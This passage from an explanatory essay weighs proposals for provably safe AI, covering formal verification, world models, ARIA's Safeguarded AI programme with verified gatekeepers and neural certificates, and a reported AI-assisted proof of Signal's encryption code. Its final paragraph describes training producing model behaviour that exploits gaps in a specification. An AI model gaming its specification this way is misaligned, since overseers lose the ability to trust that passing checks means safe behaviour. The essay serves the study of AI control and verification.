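With an ε of 0.001, this is about 90 percent for 100 steps but less than 1 percent for 5,000. Calculating it also requires knowing ε.

A critic of both papers argued that such proofs need models and data that nobody has. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that certain faults in the code could not occur, but not that the rover would land. Past Mars missions failed about half the time, and by one analysis, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk.

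Biological safety is harder to prove. *Provably safe systems* describes hypothetical software that would refuse to design a molecule unless the molecule was provably safe for humans. The critic thought this would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs measurements to start from, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that even with perfect physics, one couldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which people would have to infer from observations.

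Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusions. He said that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models in their own fields. More importantly, he argued, people can design new systems so that proofs are possible instead of having to verify the ones they have now, just as programmers avoid the halting problem by not writing programs that raise it. He also expected that by 2026 AI systems would be as good at proving theorems as people with PhDs. When someone asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like network would always act safely, he answered that his focus was on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks.

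This makes the proposal more realistic but also narrower. Others had objected that the critic misread the DNA example, since Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. If a machine refuses any sequence on a list, its specification is over its inputs and is easy to write, but the list can't include a virus that nobody has thought of. The critic's argument is strong against another system the paper describes, which would verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit for any given sequence.

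Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the AI systems people fear most are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if a system can do that, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system carrying out a plan needs to predict the effects of only one course of action, while a proof of safety has to cover every course of action the system might take. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

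### Verified software instead

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, which about a million developers use to test whether programs have the properties their authors state. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the program, and the real world. Formal methods have trouble with the gaps between these levels. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong.

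He welcomes the use of AI to write formally verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making the models themselves safe. He expects that ordinary code won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He thinks people should use ordinary code where it does perform better, but the other tasks would still need machine learning. A tool can also soon become an agent, because someone can ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and run it in a loop.

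Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks outperform ordinary code only at learning an algorithm, not at running it. Their view depends on people being able to extract algorithms from networks much larger than the one the binary adder came from.

Recent successes with verified software have come where people could write the specification. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reported that people and AI agents had produced about 6.5 million lines of formal specification and proof for the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal. The work took four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. The researchers also tried older versions of the code with known security flaws, and these failed verification. This was a useful test of the specification, which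 would have been too weak if it had accepted them. The result makes Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving look reasonable, but it doesn't make biology or people any easier to model.

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, has moved in the same direction. Dalrymple set up the £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was meant to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". He had also planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he dropped that part because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

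Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that £18 million had been moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on gatekeepers in time had become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control rely on. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two other projects, one on business processes and one on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. These applications all have narrower goals than preventing harm in general, and engineers can state many of their requirements exactly.

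Some of the systems would still contain neural networks, and Ammann hopes to verify them with neural certificates. Some certificates work like the variant in the proof that the list program stops. For a network that controls a power grid, researchers could train a second network to compute a quantity that falls as the grid returns to a stable state. A verifier then checks that the quantity always falls, which is usually much easier than finding it. Nobody has to understand either network, but someone has to define "stable" and supply a model of the grid.

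### Which difficulties are new?

Many of these problems affect ordinary software too. The proof of seL4, for example, depends on the right specification and on working hardware. Anyone who receives a proof also needs evidence that it applies to the system they are using. This is especially a problem when a chatbot runs on someone else's computers, and Ammann lists it among the programme's open questions, along with who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

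Ordinary software also has harmful users. A fully verified email program would deliver a blackmail note like any other message, and nobody would call that a fault in the proof. The program's developers treat blackmail as a matter for the police. Developers of language models could take the same position, but people expect more of a model because it can supply knowledge and plans that a criminal would otherwise lack. Part of the specification problem comes from these higher expectations and would remain even if someone rewrote the whole model as readable code.

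Other difficulties come from learning. Programmers can usually say what each part of a large program should do, even if they can't specify the whole, but nobody can say this for the parts of a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues describe work on dividing AI systems into components and automatically inferring what each must guarantee to the others, but this hasn't been done for the inside of a language model. A specification that uses concepts such as harm or deception also has to rely on a learned judge or a learned feature to define them, so it can contain the same kind of unexplained error as the model.

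Training can make those errors worse. If developers reward a model for meeting a specification, training will tend to produce behaviour that meets it, including behaviour the specification should have ruled out but didn't. A gap in seL4's specification doesn't get worse in this way, because the kernel's code doesn't change to exploit it.
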